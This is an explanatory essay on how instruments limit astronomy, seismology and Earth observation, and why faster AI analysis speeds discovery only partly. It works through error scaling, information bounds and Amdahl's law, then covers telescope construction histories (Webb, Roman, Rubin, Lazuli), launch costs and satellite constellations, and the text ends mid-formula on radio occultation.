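# Observational sciences limited by their instruments, and what that means for AI-driven discovery

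## How instruments can limit a science

Astronomy, seismology, oceanography and the study of the Earth from orbit are observational sciences. Researchers cannot put a galaxy or an ocean in a laboratory, so they rely on what their instruments record, such as light, radio waves, ground motion and water temperature. Crop research is partly observational too, since a field trial has to run for as long as the crop takes to grow. In these fields, new knowledge often follows new instruments. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) describes modern astronomy as observation-driven and cites the James Webb Space Telescope and the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, whose breakthroughs come from mismatches between existing theory and new data.

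Artificial intelligence first affects the work done after data arrive. Rao (2026), in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, reports the astronomer David Hogg's view that AI is beginning to show it can design, carry out and even referee research projects, particularly on the data-science side. Even if AI made every astronomer and geophysicist a hundred times faster at analysis, a telescope would collect starlight at the same rate, the next large earthquake on a given fault would come no sooner, and a satellite still being designed would return no data. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, considers a more general case in which machines do nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. He grants that such machines would also make it cheaper to choose and check experiments, since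 both involve reasoning, but writes that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model."

### Five kinds of limit

Measurements can be missing for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Some signals are too weak for an instrument to detect. An instrument's *sensitivity* is the weakest signal it can tell apart from noise, and improving it can take a lot of observing time. *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of the Webb telescope's near-infrared filters, moving the detection limit from magnitude 31 to magnitude 32, about two and a half times fainter, increases the total exposure from four days to roughly a month.

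A strong signal can also go unrecorded because no instrument was in the right place. If rain gauges are placed on a grid fifty kilometres apart, a stationary thunderstorm ten kilometres across has about a 3% chance of covering one. If it misses them all, the network records no rain that day. This is *undersampling*, which means measuring too sparsely in space or time to capture the variations of interest. Adding gauges or using a different instrument, such as radar, would help, but making the existing gauges more sensitive would not.

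Astronomy is also limited by the time events take. A planet on a twelve-year orbit like Jupiter's passes in front of its star at most once every twelve years, so seeing it happen twice takes at least twelve years, however good the telescope. *Limits to Research in Astrophysics* (Cantalloube and Noûs, 2026) points out that some astronomical events may take longer than humanity's lifetime. Astronomers partly get round this by comparing many objects of different ages, which works well for studying how stars change over their lives but can't replace watching a particular planet complete its orbit.

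Some sciences cannot enlarge their samples. Because light travels at a finite speed, astronomers can see only the observable universe, and there is only one. Cosmologists therefore cannot check other universes to learn whether a very large pattern on the sky is typical or a fluke. The resulting uncertainty is called *cosmic variance*. Earth scientists similarly have only one history of the planet to study.

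Sometimes the measurements exist but nobody has finished analysing them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that modern instruments, including astronomical observatories, produce more data than people alone can feasibly analyse. ALMA, an array of 66 radio dishes in Chile's Atacama Desert, keeps unusually good records of how much of its data gets used. Stoehr, Díaz Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *ALMA Publication Statistics*, found that papers published by the end of 2024 had used data from 52% of the array's observing hours. Some of the remaining data was recent, and about 70% of projects with data taken up to 2021 had led to a paper. Still, teams took a median of 2.1 years from receiving their data to publishing their first paper, compared with 1.4 years for ALMA's first observing cycle. The observatory also asked teams that had not published why. Only 22%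 replied, so the answers are a rough guide, but 38% of those who did were still preparing a paper and only 6% said the data did not contain the science they had expected.

A question is *instrument-limited* if answering it requires measurements that do not yet exist, and *analysis-limited* if researchers could answer it by analysing existing data better or faster. These labels suit questions better than whole fields or observatories. ALMA, for example, has a backlog of data to analyse, but in a typical year astronomers also request four to seven times more observing time than it can give.

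Strong gravitational lenses are a clearer example of a science limited by analysis. These are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or multiple images, and cosmologists use them to measure distances across the universe. According to *Cosmology with strong gravitational lenses* (2026), modelling a single lens well enough for this still takes months of an investigator's time and between 100,000 and a million processor-hours. Newer methods running on graphics processors can produce a detailed model in a few hours, but fully automated models are not yet reliable, so an expert has to guide each one to a physically sensible answer.

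*Measuring capacity* and *lead time* determine how quickly a field can answer instrument-limited questions. Measuring capacity is how much the field can observe per year, in a stated unit such as the area of sky covered to a given depth or the number of ocean profiles (sets of readings taken at successive depths). Lead time is the number of years from the proposal for an instrument to its first scientific data.

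### Errors and the square root

Suppose a researcher measures the same quantity n times, and each measurement carries a random error of typical size σ that is independent of the others. Some errors fall high and some low, so they partly cancel in the average, whose typical error is

σ / √n

Halving the error therefore takes four times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times the data. The same rule applies to light. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons scatters by about √N. Counting 10,000 photons measures a star's brightness to about 1%, and counting a million measures it to about 0.1%.

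The Webb figure follows from this. Astronomers add up, or "stack", repeated exposures of the same patch of sky, and stacking M of them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √M when the background dominates. One magnitude is a factor of 2.512 in brightness, so detecting an object one magnitude fainter at the same confidence takes 2.512 squared, or about 6.3, times the exposure, which turns four days into twenty-five. By the same arithmetic, magnitude 33 would take about five months and magnitude 34 nearly three years, with the telescope observing nothing else. This is why astronomers ask for bigger mirrors, not just longer exposures.

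Averaging n readings reduces their error by a factor of √n only if the errors are random and independent. If a thermometer reads half a degree too warm, the average of a thousand readings will also be half a degree too warm. Noise can also be correlated, meaning that an error in one pixel or exposure tends to come with a similar error in the next. Averaging then reduces the error by less than a factor of √n. But correlated noise has a pattern, which an algorithm can learn and use to remove some of the noise.

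### What better analysis can add

A plain average is only one way to turn data into an estimate, and a cleverer method may do better. The *Cramér–Rao bound* is the statistical result that fixes how much better. It applies to unbiased estimates, those that come out right on average with no lean towards high or low values. For any such estimate,

variance ≥ 1 / I

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probability of the observed data changes as the unknown quantity changes. If one measurement carries information I, then n independent measurements of the same kind carry nI, and the smallest possible typical error is 1/√(nI). So the square root returns, this time as a limit on every unbiased method and not just on averaging.

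*Analysis of the Cramér-Rao lower uncertainty bound in the joint estimation* (2014) calculates the bound for a star recorded on a digital detector. The smallest possible uncertainty in the star's measured light grows roughly as the square root of that light, as photon counting would suggest. The bound on the star's position depends heavily on the background, so reducing stray light greatly improves the best attainable accuracy. This improvement has to come from a darker site or a better instrument, because software cannot lower the bound after the data are recorded.

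Even for a task as old as measuring the brightness of a star, the methods in everyday use often do not reach the bound. Espinosa, Mendez and colleagues (2025), in *A review on fundamental bounds and estimators for photometry and astrometry*, report that the standard estimators reach it only in certain ranges of signal-to-noise and fall notably short when the signal is strong. They also describe recent results showing that estimating a star's light and its background together is clearly more precise than estimating one after the other.

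A second result, the *data processing inequality*, comes from information theory and covers any kind of processing at all. Let X be the state of the source, Y the recorded data and T whatever an analyst or a neural network does to the data. In the notation of *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*,

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;T(Y))

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing Y tells one about X. It is different from the Fisher information, despite the shared letter. Processing the data can preserve or lose information about the source, but it cannot add any. This may seem obvious, and Chodrow (2017) writes in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* that the field "makes common sense precise."

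Gravitational lenses illustrate the inequality. Many different mass distributions in the lensing galaxy produce the same image, an ambiguity called the mass-sheet degeneracy. Fitting the image more carefully cannot identify the right distribution, because the image does not contain that information. Measurements of how fast the stars move inside the lensing galaxy do contain it, and *Cosmology with strong gravitational lenses* warns against trying to fit every small feature of the image at the expense of those data.

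The lens example also suggests a way around the inequality, which is to bring in knowledge from elsewhere. Someone who has seen thousands of galaxies can make more of a blurred picture of one than someone who has seen none. Statisticians express such prior knowledge as probabilities assigned before looking at the new data, and Espinosa and colleagues describe a version of the Cramér–Rao bound that includes it and is most useful when the signal is weak. But prior knowledge describes earlier objects, so it helps most with familiar things and may mislead about a new kind of object.

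New analysis can therefore extract only the information that current methods leave unused, either in the data themselves or in other relevant data. The amount varies from case to case, and neither theorem gives it in advance.

Stacking treats the noise in each pixel and exposure as independent, but some of it is correlated. Guo and colleagues trained a neural network, ASTERIS, to exploit these correlations. In tests with artificial sources planted in real Webb images, it reached about 1.0 magnitude deeper than stacking. Because a stack's sensitivity improves with the square root of exposure time, that gain is equivalent to more than six times the exposure. Another test used a crowded field where a stack of 168 exposures shows 168 sources (the matching numbers are a coincidence). A plain stack of eight exposures recovered 50 of them. ASTERIS recovered 93, using the same eight exposures and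 what it had learned from other Webb images. Detecting the remaining 75 required the longer exposure.

### When only one stage gets faster

Precision is one half of the matter and calendar time is the other. Here the useful tool is *Amdahl's law*, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe computers with several processors. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) gives it in this form:

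speed-up = 1 / (1 − τ + τ/s)

Here τ is the share of the original time spent on the part that can be accelerated, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

In a ten-year project with eight years of measuring and two of analysis, τ is 0.2. Making the analysis a hundred times faster would cut those two years to about a week, so the project would take 8.02 years, an overall speed-up of about 1.25 times. Even instant analysis would leave eight years of measuring. Doubling the measuring capacity instead would shorten the project to six years. If measuring took two years and analysis eight, the same hundredfold gain in analysis would shorten the project to 2.08 years, making it nearly five times faster. If researchers must first build the instrument, the total should include its lead time. With a lead time of fifteen years, faster analysis would speed up the original project by only about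 9%.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, made a similar calculation for a hypothetical three-year laboratory project with 24 months of thinking tasks and 12 of physical work. Making the thinking 100 times faster cut the total from 36 months to 12.2, a roughly threefold speedup. When they also let robots do the physical work 25 times faster, the total fell to 3.6 months, three of which were biological processes that could not be sped up. An astronomer waiting on a twelve-year orbit can't buy anything equivalent to those robots.

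Amdahl's law assumes a fixed project. A team with very fast analysis might plan its observations better and need fewer years of them, or look for the answer in archival data instead, and the formula doesn't account for either possibility.

People disagree about how strict these limits are, and much of the disagreement is over the size of τ. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) argues that discovery now stalls waiting for researchers and could become a hundred times faster. By Amdahl's law, that would require at least 99% of the time to be spent in stages that machines can speed up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts that share at roughly 90% for biology, which caps the gain at about ten times. DeBardeleben expects access to instruments and experiments to become one of the main constraints once reasoning is easy to come by.

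## Building large telescopes: Webb, Roman, Rubin and Lazuli

Fifteen years would be a short lead time for a large telescope. The James Webb Space Telescope took about 26 years from first studies to first scientific data, and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory took about 25. Even the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, which NASA launched in August 2026, months ahead of its deadline, will have taken more than 16. Some of this time is physically unavoidable, because a large mirror has to cool slowly and engineers have to test a cold telescope in the cold, but much of the rest is spent waiting for money and approval.

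### Three construction histories

Webb observes infrared light with a 6.5-metre mirror, which had to fold to fit inside its rocket. According to Foust (2026), in *Space telescopes at light speed*, NASA began feasibility studies in the mid-1990s and at first hoped to launch in 2007 for around a billion dollars. It approved construction in 2008 and soon committed to a 2014 launch for about $5 billion. Two years later an independent panel found that this budget had never included enough reserves, and NASA moved the launch to 2018 and raised the budget to $8.8 billion. Mistakes during assembly and testing then helped delay the launch by three more years. Webb left Earth on 25 December 2021 and began its scientific work in July 2022. Universe Today's *Can Philanthropy Fast-Track a Flagship Telescope?* puts the final cost at $10 billion.

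How well Roman has kept to its budget and schedule depends on which plan it is measured against. Every ten years American astronomers rank the projects they want most in a *decadal survey*, and in 2010 they put a wide-field infrared space telescope first among large missions. They planned for a 1.5-metre mirror, a price of $1.6 billion and a launch in 2020. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, gave NASA two telescopes it no longer needed. Their mirrors were as wide as the Hubble Space Telescope's (collectSPACE, *NASA launches Roman Space Telescope to provide wide view of cosmos*, 2026), and NASA redesigned the mission around one of the telescopes. NASA approved construction in 2020, planning to launch in October 2026. After the pandemic it moved the deadline to May 2027 and raised the total budget to $4.3 billion.

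Roman launched on 30 August 2026, eight or nine months before the relaxed deadline and about two months before the earlier date. It stayed within the $4.3 billion, according to The Space Review's *Flagships on a budget* (2026). Compared with the 2010 plan, it was six years late and cost more than two and a half times as much before adjusting for inflation, though the telescope was also considerably larger. NASA released the first images on 7 December (Smith, *NASA Rejoices in First Images from Roman Space Telescope*, 2026) and planned to begin science observations in January 2027.

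Rubin is an 8.4-metre telescope on a mountain in Chile that repeatedly photographs the southern sky with a very large digital camera. The 2001 decadal survey recommended it, the 2010 survey ranked it first among ground-based projects, and the US National Science Foundation approved construction in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, reported in *Continued Cost and Schedule Increases for Major Facilities Projects in Construction* (2022) that a revised plan had added $98 million, bringing the foundation's share to $571 million. The Department of Energy paid for the camera separately. As of July 2025, the GAO listed completion for January 2026, ten months later than it had listed a year earlier. Rubin released its first images in June 2025 and began its ten-year survey on 30 June 2026.

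| Telescope | Early proposal | Construction approved | Science begins | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | mid-1990s | July 2008 | July 2022 | about 26 years |
| Roman | August 2010 | February 2020 | January 2027 (planned) | about 16 years |
| Rubin | 2001 | August 2014 | June 2026 | about 25 years |

In all three cases, roughly half the lead time had passed by the time the funder approved construction. Engineers were already making Webb's and Rubin's mirrors by then, so some of the building came before approval. Even so, faster manufacturing could have shortened only part of the delay.

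The next generation of telescopes has similar timelines. In 2006 the European Southern Observatory began detailed design of its Extremely Large Telescope, which will have a 39-metre mirror. The observatory approved construction in 2014 and, as of 2025, expected first light in March 2029. The 2021 decadal survey's first choice was NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope six to eight metres across for photographing Earth-sized planets. It will launch no sooner than the early 2040s, according to The Space Review.

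### Priorities and money

Astronomers set their priorities in a survey once a decade, and a project that narrowly misses the list may wait ten years for another chance. Projects that make the list must then wait for funding. The 2021 survey also recommended a far-infrared and an X-ray telescope, but NASA does not expect to start work on the first of these until at least the early 2030s.

The budget directly affects how quickly NASA can build space telescopes, as a study from its Goddard Space Flight Center, described in The Space Review, shows. Regina Caputo and her colleagues found that four mid-sized telescopes, at about $1.5 billion each, could supplement the flagships and at least partly address more than 80% of 85 priority questions. In one version of the plan, NASA would start a new telescope every two years. If it capped spending on the programme at $400 million a year, the gap between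 starts would grow to three or four years, and the last telescope would arrive several years later with no change to the telescopes or the engineering.

Politics also makes funding for large telescopes uncertain. The White House proposed cancelling Roman in its budget requests for 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Space Daily's *NASA's Roman Space Telescope launched today* (2026) reports that Congress restored the money each time. The White House then proposed a sharp cut in its 2026 request, when the telescope was nearly finished. For Habitable Worlds, the administration requested $3.3 million for 2026, but Congress provided $150 million, which let the team speed up early design. The administration's request for 2027 was $5 million.

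Management can shorten this stage, or at least stop it from lengthening the others. Jackie Townsend, Roman's deputy project manager, credits an early cap on the mission's cost and "forward-phased" funding, which provided more of the money near the start. A team with money available can order parts with long delivery times early and fix faults when it finds them, instead of postponing the work while still paying its engineers. Webb's 2010 review panel blamed budgeting and management for the delays up to then and found the technical work sound. Overruns as large as Webb's are also less typical than people might assume from its fame. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of 53 major projects accounted for almost half of all the agency's overruns since 2009.

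### New technology, mirrors and detectors

Webb depended on things nobody had flown before, including a folding mirror that works at about −230 °C and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. NASA spent until 2007 proving ten such technologies. Engineers can work on several of these at once, but they can't safely finish the design of a spacecraft around a part that may not work. So they prove the technology, then freeze the design, then build. A long build leaves the frozen technology looking old. Ewan Douglas, who leads work on the coronagraph for the private telescope Lazuli, told Astronomy's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt to fund space telescope, three ground-based observatories* (2026) that Webb's coronagraph technology was more than 15 years old at launch. (A coronagraph blocks a star's glare so that faint planets beside it become visible.)

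AI could probably help telescope builders most by improving simulation, which could reduce the number of prototypes they need. Engineers can use a design program to rule out a bad coronagraph in an afternoon, but the program can't establish that a new material will survive ten years of radiation and cold, so they would still need some tests even if the designers were perfect.

Large mirrors take years to make for more physical reasons. The University of Arizona cast Rubin's main mirror in 2008 and finished polishing it in 2015. A mirror that size needs about three months to cool, because glass that cools unevenly locks in stress and may crack. Opticians then repeatedly measure the surface and polish away the high spots, removing less each time, until the errors are a small fraction of a wavelength of light. The Arizona laboratory is also the only place that casts honeycomb mirrors this large,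 so a second customer has to wait for the first.

Webb's 18 mirror segments are made of beryllium, which changes shape as it cools, so technicians polished each segment warm, measured it at its operating temperature, then warmed it up and polished it again to cancel the error. The last segments were ready in 2011. A builder with more money could put more segments through this cycle at the same time, but each one would still need several rounds. Suppliers for the Extremely Large Telescope work in parallel on an industrial scale, making the 798 segments of its main mirror on production lines.

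The donated spy-satellite mirror was ready-made, but it seems not to have saved much time. Contractors had to reshape and resurface it for its new purpose, and they finished in 2020, eight years after NASA received it. The larger telescope also needed a larger spacecraft, and NASA chose to add a coronagraph. The gift did give astronomers a better telescope than they had asked for.

Roman's greatest advance over Hubble comes from its detectors and optics, since the two mirrors are the same width. Each Roman image covers more sky than the full Moon. Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, said before the launch that Roman could do in a month what would take Hubble a century, according to collectSPACE. That is a roughly thousandfold increase in measuring capacity for wide surveys. It required 18 large infrared detectors from Teledyne, which also supplied most of Webb's near-infrared detectors. Few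 firms can make such detectors good enough for a space telescope. Some of Webb's deteriorated in storage before launch, and their maker had to produce replacements. More suppliers would help, but firms have little reason to enter a market of a few telescopes a decade.

### Assembly, testing and launch

Final assembly is the most sequential part of the work. Technicians cannot test a finished observatory until every piece is in place, so one late instrument delays everyone. They shake the observatory and blast it with sound to simulate a launch, then put it in a vacuum chamber at the temperatures it will encounter in space. In 2017, Webb's mirrors and instruments spent about a hundred days in such a chamber, and much of that time went to cooling them down and warming them up.

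These tests found faults in both Roman and Webb. During Roman's thermal vacuum tests, microscopic frost built up on the detectors, and wiring near the sunshield ran hotter than expected, according to a GAO passage quoted by NIK, Poland's state audit office. The team dealt with both problems before launch. In 2018, fasteners came loose from Webb's sunshield during a sound test. Technicians had already torn the sunshield and used the wrong solvent on valves, which damaged them. An independent review attributed about a year and a half of delay to human errors of this kind, which better checking could have prevented.

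A builder can also save time by testing less. That would have been reckless for Webb, which had 344 single points of failure, any of which could have crippled the mission, and was going four times as far away as the Moon, where no astronaut could repair it. Telescopes that would cost more to lose need more testing, so the most expensive ones also tend to take the longest to build.

The launch itself takes little of the total time. Engineers lifted Roman onto a work stand at the Kennedy Space Center on 26 June 2026 (NASA, 2026), and the telescope launched nine weeks later. NASA and SpaceX had to bring the flight forward because the telescope was ready early.

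For a ground-based telescope, the equivalent work is building roads, foundations and a dome on a remote mountain. Bad weather and labour shortages can delay this work, and the pandemic closed Rubin's summit in 2020. Site construction can go on while the mirror and camera are being made, as it did for Rubin, so it adds to the lead time only if it finishes after them. GAO lists labour shortages, underperforming contractors and uncertain budgets among the reasons for delays across the National Science Foundation's large projects.

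### Commissioning and lost nights

After launch or construction, a telescope must still be commissioned before it can begin regular observations. Webb needed six months to unfold, cool down and align its 18 mirror segments. Roman's commissioning is shorter and overlaps with its three-month journey to an orbit 1.5 million kilometres away. Space Daily reports that the spacecraft was due to deploy its main antenna and aperture cover and switch on the coronagraph in the first days after launch. Rubin started its survey about a year after releasing its first public images.

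Good software can shorten alignment and calibration, and engineers can rehearse both before launch. Cooling is harder to speed up, because water trapped in a spacecraft's materials escapes slowly in space and can freeze onto cold detectors. Controllers therefore have to manage the order in which parts cool.

Even a working telescope does not observe all the time. On 15 November 2026, less than five months into its survey, Rubin stopped observing because of a fault in the chiller that cools its camera. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) describes the repair. Technicians fitted replacement valve parts on 25 November, pressure-tested the system the next morning, cooled the camera and reopened the telescope late that night, after eleven nights shut. In the week ending 26 November, its shutter was open for two hours, or 3% of the available night. Even while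 the telescope was observing, the shutter was open only 65% of the time.

Eleven nights are about 0.3% of a ten-year survey, and Rubin can make up the lost observations of galaxies, which will look the same next year. It cannot recover an exploding star that brightened and faded during the closure, so that record is lost unless another telescope observed it. The team used the time to update the software that keeps the mirrors in shape and to cover sources of stray light in the dome. A better diagnostic system might have found the fault sooner, but people would still have had to take the valve parts up the mountain and wait for the camera to cool.

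### A space telescope in a few years

Lazuli, a private space telescope, is the best challenge to the idea that large telescopes must take decades. Pete Klupar, who directs the project, promised in January 2026 to build it in three years, as Ravisetti (2026) reports in *Former CEO of Google spearheads 4 next-gen telescopes*. Its main mirror is 3.06 metres across and should collect about 70% more light than Hubble's. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy are paying for it through Schmidt Sciences, which has published no budget. Astronomy magazine reports a cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Universe Today gives $500 million.

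*The Lazuli Space Observatory* (Roy, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the intended saving to a design with three instruments, few observing modes and as little new technology as possible. Fifteen of the camera's 23 sensors are a commercial Sony model. The coronagraph will run software from ground-based telescopes on an ordinary Linux computer with a graphics processor, which is quicker to prepare than custom flight software. Universe Today reports that up to 80% of the components will be off the shelf. The team also accepts a higher chance of failure than NASA would and has only one funder to convince, which Klupar says "eliminates analysis paralysis."

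A quick launch also has scientific value. Lazuli's designers want it to point at a new target within four hours of an alert, so it can observe explosions that Rubin and Roman discover. It can do that only if it is in orbit while those telescopes are operating.

Accepting the risk can also be reasonable. If a $500 million telescope had a one-in-three chance of failing, a funder who kept building them would spend an average of $750 million for each one that worked, still far less than Roman cost. But each failure would also delay the research by several years, and the argument works only if the funder is willing to pay for another telescope. Congress might be less willing to do so after a government agency lost one.

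Lazuli's development time depends on the starting point. A team under the physicist Saul Perlmutter proposed the concept in 2020, so a launch in 2028 or 2029 would come eight or nine years later. The project approved construction in mid-2025, three or four years before that launch would take place. Roman took about six and a half years from construction approval to launch, so Lazuli would take roughly half as long. That is impressive, but the difference is much smaller than the one between three years and Webb's 26.

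The original concept for Lazuli had a 6.5-metre mirror, as wide as Webb's. Roy and colleagues write that this proved infeasible within their limits on time, risk and money, and in late 2024 the team switched to a 3.06-metre mirror. A mirror's collecting area grows with the square of its diameter, and (6.5/3.06)² is about 4.5, so Lazuli will need about four and a half times as long to gather the same light as the original design would have. Much of the project's development speed therefore came from building a smaller telescope.

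Lazuli also relies on technology that others developed slowly. Its infrared detector is the same Teledyne model that Roman uses, and Ex Terra JSC's *Order Placed for Advanced Detectors for the Lazuli Space Observatory* reports the contract. Arpita Roy of Schmidt Sciences says that NASA's slower route develops technology that did not exist, and that Lazuli is "leveraging that development to fly things quickly." A project can do this when the parts exist, but many of the parts for Habitable Worlds, which will need a coronagraph far better than any yet flown, do not exist yet.

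Lazuli's results so far come from the laboratory, and its performance in orbit is still a prediction. A coronagraph test bed similar to Lazuli's design has cut leftover starlight to less than a hundred-millionth of the star's brightness, though only in narrow bands of colour. *The Lazuli Space Observatory and its use for Cosmology* (Rigault, 2026), a set of slides by a team member, lists the preliminary design review as complete and the critical design review, which normally comes before full production, as "soon." The slides give a launch date of 2028. By October 2026, *27 Exoplanet Targets for the World's First Private Space Telescope* (Gough, 2026) gave 2029.

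Roy and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The schedule for assembly and testing is demanding, the ground software has had lower priority than the spacecraft, and nobody has yet shown the rapid-response system working as a whole. The rocket may be another difficulty. Space Launch Now's *Lazuli Space Telescope* (2026) lists the launch on Terran R, made by Schmidt's company Relativity Space. Terran R had not flown as of mid-2026, although the observatory can fit several other rockets. Universe Today notes that newer space companies have often badly underestimated how long their projects will take, but adds that Lazuli would be quick even if it took twice as long as planned. That seems right, since a launch in 2032 would come seven years after approval, about the same as Roman, at perhaps an eighth of the price.

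### Many small telescopes

The Schmidts are also funding three ground-based observatories, none of which uses a single large mirror. The Argus Array will combine about 1,200 small telescopes whose total collecting area equals that of an 8-metre mirror, and will watch 8,000 square degrees at once, nearly a fifth of the sky. The Deep Synoptic Array will spread 1,656 radio dishes across a valley in Nevada. The third, LFAST, will send light from groups of twenty small mirrors through optical fibres to instruments that split it into colours.

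Such designs remove several causes of delay. A factory can make small telescopes in parallel, a faulty one hardly matters, and astronomers can start observing with part of the array. Astronomy reports that a manufacturer began producing the Argus telescopes in summer 2025. The Deep Synoptic Array's receivers need no complex cooling, and its builders have already tested them in smaller arrays. But the Argus team had not named a site at the January 2026 announcement. Its leader expected the full array to be observing in 2027, while Ravisetti gives 2028 as the earliest date and 2029 for the Deep Synoptic Array. Gregg Hallinan, who leads the radio project, expects it to find as many radio sources in its first 24 hours as all earlier radio telescopes combined, though this can't be tested for some years.

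These arrays are possible largely because computing is cheap. Argus will produce up to 7.8 petabytes of data a night, which graphics processors will have to reduce as it arrives. In this case, faster analysis does increase measuring capacity, because it makes it practical to build an instrument that would once have produced too much data to process.

Small mirrors cannot replace large ones for everything, because the finest detail a telescope can resolve depends on the width of its mirror. If 1,200 equal mirrors have the same total area as one 8-metre mirror, each is about 23 centimetres wide. Adding their images together gives a brighter image, but it is no sharper than one of the small mirrors could make alone. Radio astronomers avoid this problem by combining the waves themselves, so an array's sharpness depends on the distance between its dishes. This is far harder with visible light,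 so the Extremely Large Telescope still needs its 39-metre mirror.

Private funding raises other concerns. In Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade's End*, the historian Jordan Bimm said that whoever pays can influence what astronomers learn about. Melodie Kao, a radio astronomer, welcomed the promise of open data but worried that the ground-based observatories are planned to run for only three to five years. She said some discoveries need longer, such as finding planets that take several years to orbit their stars.

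## Satellite constellations that watch the Earth

Mass production changed Earth observation before it reached astronomy. In 2010 a few large satellites took most of the pictures of the Earth's surface. Each of America's Landsat satellites passes over a given place once every 16 days. Planet, a company founded in 2010, now uses a fleet of small satellites to photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every day. Its standard satellite, the Dove, weighs about five kilograms and is not much bigger than a loaf of bread. Such a fleet is practical only if small satellites are cheap to launch.

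### The price of reaching orbit

Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli studied 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, they found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from over $87,000 in 1960 to around $20,000 in the early 1970s, stayed level for two decades, then dropped to $3,868 by 2025. These figures are in 2024 dollars, according to *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*.

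Terzi and Nicoli expect launch cost to fall to $1,569 by 2030 and perhaps $273 by 2040. Over the whole period, cost fell by 21.2% each time the total mass ever launched doubled. At that rate, reaching $1,569 would take nearly four more doublings, which is implausible in five years. The forecast looks more reasonable at the rate since 1989, about 44% per doubling, but that assumes the recent pace continues.

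Customers have not received all of the savings. In *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets*, the economist Akhil Rao (2026) estimates that experience should have cut the real cost of launching SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by about 70% between 2012 and 2026, but the advertised price fell by less than 6%. He argues that SpaceX has little reason to sell a launch for less than it would earn by using the rocket for its own Starlink internet satellites. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX's Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* reports that the list price rose from $70 million in 2025 to $74 million in 2026.

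Small satellites benefited more from shared launches. When SpaceX's shared-launch programme was new, SpaceNews reported a base price of $1 million for up to 200 kilograms and $5,000 for each extra kilogram. SpaceX's *Smallsat Rideshare Program* now advertises $350,000 for 50 kilograms and $7,000 for each extra kilogram. The rate per kilogram has gone up, but the smallest purchase costs about a third as much. Ten Doves would fit within the 50 kilograms, at $35,000 each before the cost of the equipment that releases them. One Falcon 9 carried 130 payloads on 1 October 2026, according to Next Spaceflight. Space on these flights is running short, and Payload says SpaceX is reportedly taking no orders for its main shared flights beyond late 2028 or early 2029.

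SpaceX intends to reuse both stages of its new rocket, Starship, which could make launches much cheaper. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 Starlink satellites, despite losing an engine during ascent (Foust's *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, but the booster had to come down in the Gulf of Mexico (Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in September that the company would probably refly both stages early in 2027.

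SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives Starship's design capacity as 100 tonnes and sets a goal of cutting launch costs by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) calculates that prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if Starship flew around 180 times a year. Starship has flown 15 times since 2023.

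### A picture of the land every day

Planet had more than 150 satellites when SpaceX began selling shared launches, and reported a fleet of about 200 by the mid-2020s. Most are Doves, which follow one another around an orbit that passes near the poles while the Earth turns beneath them. A satellite 500 kilometres up circles the Earth about 15 times a day, so its daylight passes cross the equator roughly 2,600 kilometres apart. Each Dove photographs a strip about 30 kilometres wide, so filling the gap takes around ninety working satellites. With half as many, Planet would photograph each place every two days. Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, so a daily pass often doesn't give a clear view of the ground.

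A large fleet also makes failures much less serious. A rocket explosion in 2014 destroyed 26 Doves, and Planet built more. It replaces its satellites every few years anyway, so newer cameras reach orbit far sooner than they would if each satellite were designed to last fifteen years.

### Weather profiles from navigation signals

Some small satellites measure the atmosphere by *radio occultation*, which uses signals that GPS and other navigation satellites already broadcast. A radio receiver in low orbit tracks a navigation satellite as it sets behind the Earth. The signal then passes through the atmosphere almost edge-on, and the air bends it downwards, by up to about one degree near the ground. As the satellite sinks, the signal passes through lower and lower layers, so the receiver scans the atmosphere from top to bottom in a minute or two.

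The bending slightly changes the frequency at which the signal arrives. Analysts know where both satellites are and how fast they are moving, so they can calculate the frequency they would receive if there were no air, and work out the bending angle α from the difference. Comparing two broadcast frequencies lets them remove most of the additional bending caused by charged particles higher up. They then convert the angles into the air's refractive index n, which describes how much the air slows the signal:

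ln n(a) = (1/π) ∫ α(x) / √(x² − a²) dx, from x = a to infinity

Here a is roughly the distance from the centre of the Earth to the lowest point on the signal's path. The formula assumes that the atmosphere is arranged in even spherical layers. The refractive index is very close to 1, so meteorologists use N, which is a million times (n − 1). It depends on the pressure P, the temperature T and the water-vapour pressure e:

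N = 77.6 P/T + 373,000 e/T²

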